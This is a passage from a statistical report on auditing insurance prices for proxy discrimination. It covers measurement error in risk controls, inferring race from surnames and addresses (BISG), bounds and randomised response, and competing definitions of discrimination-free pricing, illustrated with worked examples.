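The extra $40 is a real expense, so checking the accounts would reveal no error. Whether an insurer may pass it on to group 1 is a legal and ethical question. The same applies to costs from outside the insurance industry, for example if a city neglects the roads in minority neighbourhoods, so drivers there have more accidents.

The error can also go in the other direction. If insurers reject more of group 1's valid claims, payouts understate group 1's losses. An audit that measures risk by payouts then passes a price based on payouts and misses that group 1 receives less for its claims. In the same audit, a price based on actual losses looks like an overcharge.

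Bias and noise can cancel out. Ritov and colleagues construct an example with a noisy test score that favours the group with higher average ability. With the right amount of bias, the best estimate of ability from a given score is the same for both groups. Using the score therefore looks fair, but people of equal ability from different groups receive different scores on average.

For an insurer that charges true expected cost, the same reasoning gives

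gap = (1 − k)(μ₁ − μ₀) − kb

where b is the amount by which the records overstate group 1's cost. With a true difference of $50 and a reliability of 0.8, noise adds $10 to the gap. If the records overstate group 1's cost by $12.50, the bias subtracts $10 and the insurer passes. If they overstate it by $25, the insurer appears to undercharge group 1 by $10. The auditor sees only the final gap and cannot work out k and b from it.

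### Controlling for too much

Adding controls to account for missing factors can hide the discrimination the audit is meant to find. Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias, a term they take from the legal scholar Ian Ayres.

Ayres illustrated it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees, and the Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for having a diploma would have shown a smaller racial gap, concealing the effect of the very requirement the case was about. Jung and colleagues add that an audit of redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, would find nothing if it controlled for neighbourhood.

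Their own evidence comes from 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups as for white pedestrians. When the researchers controlled for everything officers had recorded before the frisk, the ratio fell to about 1.2.

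They then controlled only for risk. Using stops from 2008 and 2009, they trained a model to predict whether a frisk would find a weapon, and applied it to the stops from 2010 and 2011. Among people with the same predicted risk, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about twice the odds of being frisked as white pedestrians. The ratio was higher than in the raw data because the white pedestrians whom police stopped were more likely to have a weapon (2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians).

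The two regressions give different results because records such as "furtive movements" correlated with race but hardly predicted weapons. The full regression weighted these records by how much they had influenced officers' decisions to frisk, while the risk model weighted them only by how well they predicted a weapon.

Jung and colleagues checked their method on ten million simulated stops in which the decision to frisk depended on the recorded circumstances and not directly on race. At equal risk, the odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians, because the simulated officers gave weight to circumstances that did not predict weapons. The full regression found almost no difference between the groups, while the risk-adjusted regression came close to the correct ratios.

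An insurance audit could do the same by predicting claims and comparing prices at equal predicted cost, but the result would depend on which variables go into the prediction. If the auditor and the insurer both leave out A and use only X, the insurer's permitted rating variables, R and P are the same estimate and the price passes by construction. In the first section's example, ZIP code picked up an $80 cost difference due entirely to the areas' group shares. A prediction from X would include the same $80, and the audit would treat it as legitimate. The price passes by construction whenever R is the insurer's own pricing model, even if that model is inaccurate.

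Jung and colleagues avoid this by including race in the risk model. They argue that leaving out protected characteristics can make risk estimates worse, and point out that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. In insurance, however, if group 1 drivers cost $100 more than group 0 drivers with the same X, an insurer that charged them $100 more because of their group would pass the test. The method measures price differences that cost does not justify, so it is of limited use where the law forbids charging by group even when costs differ.

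### Choosing between imperfect measures

The risk measures available to an auditor differ mainly in which of these errors they invite.

| Risk measure | Main strength | Main weakness | Likely effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's own claims | No pricing model involved | Mostly luck | The group with higher true costs looks overcharged |
| Expected claims from a model | Much less noise | Misses factors outside the model and may include proxies | Either direction; a price from the same model passes |
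| The insurer's own losses by area | Reflects its actual customers | Few claims per area; the insurer may have used the same data to set prices | Shared errors can hide a disparity |
| Market-wide losses by area | More claims, and less influence from any one insurer | Other insurers' customers may differ | Legitimate differences between insurers look like group effects |

A driver's own claims are a poor control for risk. If annual claims per car have a standard deviation of $2,000 around their expected value, and expected costs have a standard deviation of $200 across drivers, one year of claims has a reliability of about 0.01. Controlling for those claims would leave about $49.50 of a $50 difference in expected cost between groups.

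Averages over an area are less noisy because luck partly cancels out. If true average costs vary by $50 between similar areas, a year of data on 1,600 cars gives a reliability of 0.5, and 6,400 cars give 0.8. An insurer with a quarter of the market would need four years of claims to match one year of market-wide data, and some of those claims would be out of date by then. Huang and Hooker had a similar problem even with market-wide figures, because they compared 2017 premiums with claims from 2012 to 2014.

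Expected cost is closest to what an auditor wants to control for. Hansen and colleagues define a benchmark risk price for each type of policyholder, calculated from the distribution of possible claims. This benchmark differs from both the claims that actually occur and the premium the insurer charges. But a policyholder's type may not be observable, so in practice someone has to estimate the benchmark with a model.

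The result also depends on the data the insurer uses to set prices. If the insurer charges each area exactly the average claims cost in the auditor's records, including variation due to chance, its prices pass however noisy the records are. An insurer with better estimates fails if average costs differ between the groups. A pass is therefore more convincing if the auditor's claims data come from a source the insurer did not use.

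A variable's role can change between audits. Huang and Hooker treat the state's claims figures as a legitimate control when they compare average prices, but as the suspected proxy when they test for proxy discrimination.

### Checking how far the result depends on R

For noise, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis with a range of assumed reliabilities. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, gives a correction for linear models that, with two groups, amounts to

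corrected gap = ΔP − (β/k) × ΔR

where ΔP and ΔR are the raw differences in average price and recorded cost, and β is the coefficient on recorded cost in the regression with group included. Suppose group 1 pays $70 more on average, its recorded cost is $50 higher, and prices rise by 80 cents for each extra dollar of recorded cost.

| Assumed reliability | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
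| Corrected gap | $30 | $26 | $20 | $13 | $3 | −$10 |

The uncorrected estimate is $30. To conclude that Group 1 still pays more at equal true risk, the auditor only has to show that the reliability is above 0.57. *Beyond Mean Score Differences*, a study of language and cognitive tests in China, uses the same approach with assumed reliabilities of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 based on published estimates.

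An auditor can estimate the reliability by splitting the claims data into two periods. If the two sets of area averages have a correlation of 0.67 within groups, the reliability of both periods combined is about 0.8. Pearl shows more generally that an auditor who has two measures with independent errors doesn't need to know the reliability. But splitting the data by period treats real changes in risk as noise and misses any error that affects both periods, such as a lasting bias in claims handling.

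Without such outside information, the data cannot show whether prices depend on group membership at equal true risk. Sajadi (2026), in *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error*, gives an example with three standardised variables, which here could be price, group share and recorded risk. Recorded risk has a correlation of 0.3 with both price and group share, which have a correlation of 0.18 with each other. The same data could arise whether half or a quarter of the variance of recorded risk is noise. If half is noise, true risk explains the whole 0.18, but if only a quarter is, a covariance of 0.06 between price and group share remains at equal true risk.

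Sajadi's test requires the auditor to supply a lower limit on the ratio of true variation to noise in the risk measure. A ratio of 4 corresponds to a reliability of 0.8. The test then calculates the most dependence that noise could create and rejects conditional independence only if the observed dependence is larger. The limit becomes less informative as the number of risk variables grows, so the test is most powerful with only a few.

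*An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) tries a related method that can also return "unknown". In simulations with 10,000 observations, the method falsely found dependence far less often than uncorrected tests did, but it returned "unknown" more often as the noise increased.

Correcting for noise also requires more data. In one set of Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, detecting a partial correlation of 0.2 with 80% power took about 200 observations when the control was measured perfectly, 400 when its reliability was 0.8 and 2,300 when its reliability was 0.4.

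To deal with missing factors, Jung and colleagues adapt a method that Rosenbaum and Rubin published in 1983. They imagine an unrecorded yes-or-no factor, such as whether the pedestrian gave suspicious answers. The analyst has to assume how common the factor is in each group, how much it raises the chance of a frisk, and how much it raises the chance of finding a weapon. Jung and colleagues let the factor be as common or rare as possible in each group, and let it as much as triple the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The disparities remain throughout this range.

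To check that tripling was a reasonable limit, they deleted 20 important variables from their simulated data and repeated the analysis. The resulting range easily covered the true disparities. Deleting the variables had little effect on the estimates, because a missing factor matters only if it is fairly common and related to race, risk and the decision to frisk. Most of the deleted variables lacked at least one of these properties.

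A simpler version works for prices. To explain a $30 gap, a factor that justifies a $100 higher premium would have to be 30 percentage points more common in group 1 at equal R. A factor that justifies a $50 higher premium would have to be 60 points more common. An insurer that attributes the gap to a missing factor can report the factor's effect on claims and how common it is in each group, and the auditor can check both.

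Over-control requires a different check, because the question is whether a variable belongs in R at all. The auditor can choose the main version in advance, then run the audit with and without each disputed variable and report both gaps. If the gap is $30 without ZIP code in R and $2 with it, the verdict depends on whether ZIP code is a legitimate reason to charge more.

None of these methods can detect bias in the claims records from prices, group membership and R alone. The auditor needs evidence from outside the pricing data, such as a review of claim files that compares what insurers paid each group for similar accidents. If the review showed that unequal handling had raised group 1's recorded costs by $40 per driver, the auditor could subtract $40 from each group 1 driver's R and rerun the test.

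## What if group membership has to be inferred?

Errors in the group indicator, A, can distort an audit as much as errors in the risk measure. US insurers rarely record race, and most lenders outside the mortgage market are not allowed to collect it, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. Auditors therefore estimate race from names and addresses. Such estimates helped the bureau reach a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) recount in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*.

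### From a name and an address to a probability

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then updates that share using the place where the person lives. For surname s and area g, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(A = 1 | s, g) = Pr(A = 1 | s) Pr(g | A = 1) / [Pr(A = 1 | s) Pr(g | A = 1) + Pr(A = 0 | s) Pr(g | A = 0)]

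Suppose 40% of people with a driver's surname belong to group 1. The driver's ZIP code is home to 3 in every 10,000 members of group 1 nationwide and 1 in every 10,000 members of group 0. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its ZIP code rate gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for group 1 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for group 0, so the probability that the driver belongs to group 1 is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.6), or 67%.

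A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name. If this driver's first name is twice as common in group 1, the ratio becomes 2.4 to 0.6 and the probability rises to 80%. First names help because Black and white Americans often share surnames but tend to have more distinctive first names, as *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) explains. *Testing racial predictions with BISG* (2026) gives a real example of the address step, in which 34% of Americans named Johnson are Black but the estimate for a Johnson in Essex County, New Jersey, is 74%.

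Multiplying the probabilities assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within each racial group, but relatives with the same surname often live near each other. The assumption can also fail when racial categories are broad. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US. They nonetheless find that BISG is generally well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the people given a 70% probability of belonging to a group do belong to it.

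### Labels or probabilities

The auditor can label each driver with the most likely group, or keep the probabilities and count the driver above as two-thirds of a group 1 driver and one-third of a group 0 driver. Under the second method, the average price for group 1 is Σ eᵢPᵢ / Σ eᵢ, where eᵢ is the probability that driver i belongs to group 1.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, show how much the choice between labelling people and weighting them by probability can matter. In their example, a lender approves all 100 applicants in a rich neighbourhood and none of the 100 in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood is 70% group 0 and the poor one is 70% group 1, so the true approval rates are 70% for group 0 and 30% for group 1, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group finds a gap of 100 points. Weighting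 each applicant by the neighbourhood's group shares gives exactly 40.

Weighting works here because neighbours get the same decision whatever their group. It fails if decisions differ by group among people with the same name and address. Suppose an insurer charges group 1 drivers $30 more than group 0 drivers, and BISG gives half of all drivers an 80% probability of belonging to group 1 and the other half 20%. The first half pays $18 more on average, because it contains 60 percentage points more group 1 drivers. Labelling each driver with the more probable group therefore gives a gap of $18, and weighting gives only $10.80.

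For two groups, the general result is

weighted gap = true gap − E[e(1 − e)Δ] / [p(1 − p)]

where p is group 1's overall share and Δ is the price gap among people with the same name and address. If group 1 pays more than group 0 among such people, weighting understates the disparity, however many drivers the auditor has.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on about 17 million mortgage applications that included self-reported race. They estimated race probabilities from addresses alone because the public data omit names. Labels overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the probability required for a label from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants without a label, up from 6.5%.

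### A test on drivers whose race is known

Xin, Hooker and Huang tested proxy race labels on car insurance prices in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. They took 1,851,858 licensed drivers from North Carolina's voter file, which records name, address and self-reported race. They assigned each driver the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code. The standard driver has a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so racial differences in these premiums can come only from location, age and gender.

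They then labelled each voter with the most likely group according to BIFSG. Of the voters labelled Black, 73.9% had reported being Black. The method labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as white, and 82,036 white voters as Black.

Mislabelling turns each estimated group effect into a mixture:

estimated effect for label j = Σₖ (share of people with label j who truly belong to group k) × (true effect for group k)

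White drivers had the lowest average premiums, so white drivers mislabelled as Black lower the average for drivers labelled Black, and Black drivers mislabelled as white raise the average for the comparison group. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced each driver's premium with the average for the driver's true group and regressed those averages on the labels. They also regressed the actual premiums on the labels.

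| Monthly gap relative to white drivers | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | BIFSG labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

When people are assigned to the wrong groups, the mixing alone shrinks every gap between group averages. Xin and colleagues prove that mixing must reduce the overall variation between those averages if, for every pair of groups, equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction. They call the errors between Black and white voters comparatively balanced, although the number of Black voters mislabelled as white was 1.7 times the number of white voters mislabelled as Black.

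With the actual premiums, the labels overstated the gap for Black drivers by 29%, because premiums also vary within each racial group and the labels pick up part of this variation. A Black driver in a mostly Black ZIP code is more likely to get the correct label than one in a mostly white ZIP code, and mostly Black ZIP codes tend to have higher premiums. For every 1,000 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number expected from the statewide average share, the labels overcounted Black voters by another 224. This pattern remained with controls for local income, poverty and unemployment.

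The labels still overstated the gap for Black drivers after controls were added. Adjusted for age and gender, the gap was $2.55 with self-reported race and $3.26 with labels. Adding the three neighbourhood measures reduced these figures to $1.74 and $2.27. The gap for Asian drivers was nearly the same with self-reported race as with labels, and the gap for Hispanic drivers went from slightly understated to slightly overstated. The study has no claims data, so none of these gaps is measured at equal risk.

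An auditor who knew the error rates could try to undo the mixing, but in this case that would make the estimate worse. Reversing the mixture formula raises the estimated gap for Black drivers from $3.42 to about $5.20, nearly twice the true figure, because the formula accounts for the shrinkage but not for the link between labels and location.

Xin and colleagues recommend treating such audits as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. They do not propose a correction of their own, but they point to better inference models, bounds on the disparity, and trusted third parties that hold demographic data. Their results matter for Colorado, whose draft rules for life insurers rely on BIFSG.

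### Why location is a particular problem for a conditional test

Random errors in the inferred labels weaken a test of conditional independence but do not cause false alarms. If P ⟂ A | R holds, and the errors are independent of price among people of the same group and risk, then price is also independent of the label at equal risk. BISG breaks the condition on errors because it infers group membership partly from address, which insurers often use to set prices.

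Suppose 200 drivers have the same expected cost. Half live in ZIP code M, where the insurer charges $400, and half in ZIP code W, where it charges $360. Group 1 makes up 70% of the drivers in M and 30% in W, so it pays $16 more on average than group 2. The inferred labels are right for 90% of drivers in their ZIP code's majority group but only 50% of those in the minority group. They put 78 drivers from M and 22 from W in group 1, so the gap appears to be $22.40.

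The labels can also create a gap where none exists. BISG uses the makeup of the whole population, which may differ from that of an insurer's customers. If half the customers in each ZIP code belong to group 1, both groups pay $380 on average and conditional independence holds. With the same error rates as before, the labels put 70 drivers from M and 30 from W in group 1, so group 1 appears to pay $16 more.

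Controlling for ZIP code would remove the false gap, but it would also hide any real discrimination by ZIP code. Claims costs also vary by location. If minority areas have higher average costs, the labels will overcount minority drivers at high risk levels and undercount them at low ones. A price gap that is the same at every risk level can then appear to change with risk.

The District of Columbia audit also labelled each policyholder with their most likely race. Insurers there cannot price by territory, which removes the most direct way for location to affect price, so mixing between groups may have made the $271 gap too small. But the age of a car or a lapse in cover may also vary by neighbourhood, which could make the estimate too large.

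### When the data allow only a range

Kallus and colleagues ask what an auditor can learn without assuming anything about these errors. The auditor has one dataset with prices, names and addresses, and another, like the census, with names, addresses and group membership, but cannot match individuals between the two.

Suppose 100 drivers share a surname and ZIP code, 60 of them belong to group 1, and 50 pay more than $400. Group 0 has only 40 members, so at least 10 of the 50 drivers paying more than $400 must be in group 1, and all 50 could be. The share of group 1 paying more than $400 is therefore between 17% and 83%. If it is 17%, everyone in group 0 pays more than $400, and if it is 83%, no one in group 0 does. The gap between the groups (group 1 minus group 0) could be anything from −83 to +83 percentage points.

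In general, if e is group 1's share among people with the same name and address, and h is the share of those people with high premiums, the bounds are

max(0, e + h − 1) ≤ Pr(A = 1 and high premium) ≤ min(e, h)

An auditor combines the bounds over all names and addresses. If two equally large sets of drivers are 60% and 40% group 1, and half of each set pays more than $400, the overall gap between the groups could be anywhere from −80 to +80 points. If the shares were 95% and 5%, the gap would be between −10 and +10. These ranges already assume unlimited data, so collecting data on more drivers would not narrow them.

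The range shrinks to a single number if names and addresses perfectly predict either the group or the price. The second case can arise with quotes for a standard driver, as in the North Carolina data, where ZIP code, age group and gender determine the premium exactly. An auditor with accurate racial shares for each combination could have calculated the true gap by weighting, without knowing anyone's race. Real policies also depend on driving records, credit and many other factors. To get an exact answer at equal risk, the auditor would need racial shares for every combination of those variables and R, which census tables don't provide.

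Kallus and colleagues calculated the bounds for 14,903 mortgage applications, using the applicant's county, income or both to predict race. The ranges contained the true gaps in approval rates, but they were wide and all included zero. Adding income to county barely helped. County and income are weaker predictors of race than the surname and precise address that BISG uses, so the width of these ranges is a poor guide to how BISG would do.

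### Using surnames to choose a point within the range

The auditor has to add an assumption to get a single estimate. Weighting assumes that price is independent of race among people with the same name and address. McCartan and colleagues assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, address and other recorded characteristics. Their method, BIRDiE, compares people in the same area whose surnames imply different probabilities of belonging to each race.

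In the earlier example, suppose the two halves of the drivers live in the same area and differ only in surname. Those with an 80% probability of belonging to group 1 pay $18 more than those with a 20% probability. A difference of 60 percentage points corresponds to $18, so a difference of 100 corresponds to $30, the true surcharge. Thousands of surnames give far more equations than unknowns, and BIRDiE fits them all with a Bayesian model.

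McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on party registration in North Carolina. The true difference between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular method based on BISG alone estimated a difference of 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated 48.5.

*ℓBISG* (2026) describes the surname assumption as more credible in many settings than the assumption behind weighting. The surname assumption would fail if an insurer or its agents treated customers differently because of their names. It could also fail where surnames reflect national origin within a broad category such as "Asian" and prices differ by origin. A conditional audit must also include risk, but the census does not record how risk is distributed by race. McCartan and colleagues describe a way to add such variables one at a time.

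### ZIP codes are not people

An auditor who compares areas doesn't have to infer anyone's race, because the census gives the minority share of each ZIP code. The auditor may still have to decide what counts as a minority area, and that choice changed the conclusion about Progressive. A larger problem is that a pattern across areas may not hold across the individuals who live in them.

Chen and colleagues give a second lending example. The lender approves 70% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 in the poor one. Group 1's approval rate is 10 points higher in each neighbourhood but 10 points lower overall, because most of its members live in the poor one.

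An auditor who sees only neighbourhood totals finds approval rates of 73% where group 0 makes up 70% of applicants and 27% where it makes up 30%. A straight line through these two points implies that the approval rate would be 115 percentage points higher in an area with only group 0 applicants than in an area with none. A gap above 100 points is impossible, and the direction is also wrong, because the lender treats group 0 applicants worse than other applicants in the same neighbourhood. Estimating individual differences from area totals is known as ecological inference, and McCartan and colleagues warn that its methods need strong assumptions that are hard to check.

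ProPublica's audit has the same limit. It found that an imaginary teacher would pay more in many minority ZIP codes than in other ZIP codes with similar claims costs, which is evidence about how insurers price places. It cannot show whether a Black driver pays more than a white neighbour of equal risk, because each insurer gave only one quote per ZIP code. If an insurer charged by credit score, and scores differed by race among neighbours of equal risk, the audit would not detect the resulting difference in prices.

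### Asking people instead

The direct alternative is to ask customers their race without showing the insurer their answers. A trusted third party can collect the answers, receive prices and risk measures from the insurer, and return only the test results. This requires no census tables, and a fairly small sample can be enough. Suppose 10,000 customers of equal risk answer, half from each group, and prices within each group have a standard deviation of $150. The standard error of the gap in average price is then $3. This sample would be more useful than inferred labels for a million drivers if errors in those labels biased the estimated gap by $10.

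The main drawback of asking customers for their group membership is that some will not answer, and those who do may be unrepresentative. If group 1 customers with high premiums are the least willing to respond, the audit will understate the gap. The insurer has prices for everyone, so the third party can check whether respondents pay the same on average as non-respondents, but it cannot check this separately for each group.

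People may be more willing to state their group if nobody can be sure that the recorded answer is true. Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, creates this uncertainty by deliberately adding errors. With two groups, the system records a person's true group with probability π and the other group otherwise. At π = 0.9, a member of group 1 is nine times as likely as a member of group 0 to be recorded as "group 1".

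Unlike BISG's errors, these errors are unrelated to price, location and risk by design. If prices are independent of the true group at equal risk, they are also independent of the recorded group, so the errors cause no false alarms. But they do shrink a real gap. For two groups of equal size, the measured gap is 2π − 1 times the true gap, and the auditor can correct it by dividing by that factor. Dividing also increases the standard error, shown here for the same 10,000 customers and a true gap of $30.

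| Probability of recording the true group | Gap before correction | Standard error after correction | Sample needed for the original precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $30 | $3.00 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | $24 | $3.75 | 15,600 |
| 0.8 | $18 | $5.00 | 27,800 |
| 0.7 | $12 | $7.50 | 62,500 |

*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) uses this technique to set prices, not to audit them. A third party combines the insurer's data with the altered group records and estimates the expected cost for each group. It then averages those costs with weights that don't depend on the customer's other characteristics. For two groups, one term in the paper's upper limit on the extra prediction error grows by the factor 1/(2π − 1), as do the standard errors in the table. In a simulation with 5,000 policyholders, accuracy fell slightly when π went from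 0.9 to 0.8 and more sharply from 0.8 to 0.7.

They also consider the case where the third party does not know π. It can estimate π from customers whose group is certain, but an error in that estimate can substantially change the corrected gap. If π is 0.7, the corrected gap in the table's last row is $24 when the auditor assumes 0.75 and $40 when the auditor assumes 0.65. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that underestimating π did more harm than overestimating it. An auditor who only wants to test whether the gap is zero does not need to know π.

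## Does failing or passing the test show whether there is proxy discrimination?

Even if an auditor measures price, risk and group membership perfectly, the test shows only whether people of equal risk pay different prices depending on their group. Proxy discrimination is about how the insurer set those prices, and two insurers can set the same prices in different ways. So prices can fail the test without proxy discrimination, and they can pass even though the insurer's model works by inferring people's group. Researchers also disagree about what counts as proxy discrimination.

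### Competing definitions

In a 2020 law review article, Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz apply the term "proxy discrimination" to a variable that helps predict claims because of its link to a protected group. The ZIP codes in the first section fit this definition because their $80 cost difference came entirely from their group shares. Age probably doesn't fit it. Many variables predict claims partly because of their link to a protected group and partly for other reasons.

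Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, define proxy discrimination as a property of the pricing rule, the procedure that turns an insurer's data into prices. They imagine a second insurer with the same mix of groups, the same mix of rating variables X, and the same distribution of claims for every combination of group and X. The two insurers differ only in how strongly group and X are associated. A rule avoids proxy discrimination if a person with a given X gets the same price from both insurers. If the price changes, the rule must have used the association between X and group membership, even if nobody intended it to.

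A third approach, taken in *A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025), defines direct and indirect discrimination using a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In such definitions, an arrow straight from group to price represents direct discrimination. If group membership affects where people live, and the insurer charges by location, there is also an indirect path from group to price.

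In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) instead call a price free of discrimination if a small change in the distribution of the protected variable would leave it unchanged. Their method achieves this by reweighting the possible outcomes as little as possible while keeping expected losses the same.

### The unaware price and the discrimination-free price

The definition based on inference leads to a formula for a corrected price. Let m(x, a) be the expected claims cost of a customer with rating variables x who belongs to group a:

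m(x, a) = E[cost | X = x, A = a]

An insurer that knew both x and a could not predict costs more accurately than this. If it leaves A out of the model, its best prediction is the unaware price, the weighted average of group costs from the first section:

U(x) = Σₐ m(x, a) × Pr(A = a | X = x)

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, replace each group's share at x with a fixed weight w(a), which gives the discrimination-free price:

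D(x) = Σₐ m(x, a) × w(a)

The usual weights are the groups' shares of all the insurer's customers. For two groups, subtracting one price from the other gives

U(x) − D(x) = (q(x) − w) × (m(x, 1) − m(x, 0))

where q(x) is group 1's share among customers with that x, and w is its fixed weight. The two prices differ only if x carries information about the group *and* the groups have different costs at the same x. Lindholm and colleagues give an example where the cost difference disappears. If a device in the car records how someone drives, the driver's gender may add nothing to the prediction of claims, and the unaware price then needs no correction even if men and women drive differently.

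Calculating the discrimination-free price requires knowing the group membership of at least some customers. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network that estimates a separate cost for each group and predicts group membership for customers who have not stated it. On synthetic data, the network was about as accurate as a standard one when every customer's group was known. When much of the group data was missing, it did far better than a standard network trained only on customers with complete records.

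### Two portfolios with the same prices

A hypothetical insurer shows why the test cannot identify proxy discrimination. It has one rating variable, x, which is 0 for suburban drivers and 1 for city drivers. Its customers are split evenly between the two areas and between the two groups. Group 1 makes up 20% of the suburban drivers and 80% of the city drivers.

The expected cost of claims could depend only on a driver's group (the *group-cost portfolio*) or only on where the driver lives (the *location-cost portfolio*).

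| | Group-cost portfolio | Location-cost portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost in the suburbs, group 0 | $100 | $120 |
| Expected cost in the suburbs, group 1 | $200 | $120 |
| Expected cost in the city, group 0 | $100 | $180 |
| Expected cost in the city, group 1 | $200 | $180 |
| Unaware price, suburbs and city | $120 and $180 | $120 and $180 |
| Discrimination-free price, suburbs and city | $150 and $150 | $120 and $180 |

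In the group-cost portfolio, the unaware price is 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $200 = $120 in the suburbs and 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $200 = $180 in the city. Location predicts claims only because it predicts group membership, so it is a proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense. The discrimination-free price is $150 for everyone, which removes the whole difference. In the location-cost portfolio, city driving costs $60 more for both groups, so there is nothing to correct.

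An auditor who controls for expected cost given location will pass both portfolios, because that risk measure is identical to the price. If the auditor instead controls for each driver's own claims, both fail. In the group-cost portfolio, claims are independent of location within each group, so at every level of claims, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in the city. Group 1 therefore pays an average of $168, which is $36 more than the $132 group 0 pays.

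In the location-cost portfolio, claims carry only a little information about location if annual claims have a standard deviation of $2,000. A regression of price on claims and group gives the same $36 gap to within a cent. Here the gap is a false alarm caused by noise in the risk measure.

Even knowing each driver's true expected cost would not help. The location-cost portfolio would pass because prices equal costs. The group-cost portfolio would also pass, but only because every driver with an expected cost of $100 is in group 0 and every driver with an expected cost of $200 is in group 1, so there are no drivers from different groups with the same expected cost to compare.

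The auditor has to split the claims data by group *within* each location to tell the portfolios apart. In the group-cost portfolio, drivers in group 1 cost $100 more than drivers in group 0 in both the city and the suburbs. In the location-cost portfolio, the two groups cost the same within each location. A regression can extend this comparison to many rating variables.

The comparison needs a lot of data because claims vary widely. With a standard deviation of $2,000, an auditor would need a year of claims from about 20,000 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting the $100 difference at the 5% level. The auditor also has to know which group each driver belongs to. ProPublica's ZIP code averages do not separate drivers by race, so reanalyzing them cannot show which of the two portfolios Illinois resembles more. The District of Columbia's policy records are better suited, although errors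 in the inferred race labels would make the comparison less accurate.

### Passing and failing for other reasons

Lindholm and colleagues argue that neither group fairness nor the absence of proxy discrimination guarantees the other. In a 2022 discussion paper, they construct a market with two rating variables. A customer's expected claims equal the first variable. The second affects only how widely claims vary around that average. Both variables correlate with the protected characteristic, but someone who knows them learns nothing more about claims from the customer's group. The insurer charges expected claims, so there is no proxy discrimination.

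The price nonetheless violates all three of the best-known group fairness criteria. It violates demographic parity because the first variable correlates with group membership. It also violates equalized odds, which here requires P ⟂ A given the customer's actual claims. Predictive parity requires claims to be independent of group among people who pay the same price. The price violates this too because the second variable, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected characteristic, changes the spread of claims, although average claims at the same price are equal across groups.

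They expected conditional versions of these criteria to behave in much the same way, but this was an intuition they did not prove, and it does not hold for every risk measure. In their own example, the price equals expected claims, so it passes if the auditor controls for expected claims. Their result is a good reason to distrust audits that control for each customer's actual claims, but it is less relevant to audits that control for an accurate estimate of expected cost.

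Prices can also pass every version of the test despite proxy discrimination. Take the same suburbs and city, and suppose that city driving adds $60 to the expected cost while belonging to group 1 reduces it by $100. Drivers in group 0 cost $170 in the suburbs and $230 in the city, and drivers in group 1 cost $70 and $130. The unaware price is

suburbs: 0.8 × $170 + 0.2 × $70 = $150
city: 0.2 × $230 + 0.8 × $130 = $150

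Everyone pays $150, so no test can find a relationship between price and group, whatever the risk measure. But the city price includes an implicit discount because city drivers probably belong to group 1, and this discount cancels the $60 that city driving adds. If group 1 were spread evenly between the two areas, the same pricing rule would charge $120 in the suburbs and $180 in the city. The rule therefore proxy-discriminates under the 2024 definition.

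Removing this proxy discrimination would make the groups' prices less equal. The discrimination-free prices are again $120 and $180, and group 1 would pay $36 more than group 0 on average, even though its members cost $64 less.

Lindholm and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated health insurance market where costs rise with age. In this market, women are younger than men on average and have extra costs between ages 20 and 40. When age and sex were strongly correlated, the discrimination-free price produced a larger gap between women's and men's average premiums than either the unaware price or the price that used sex directly.

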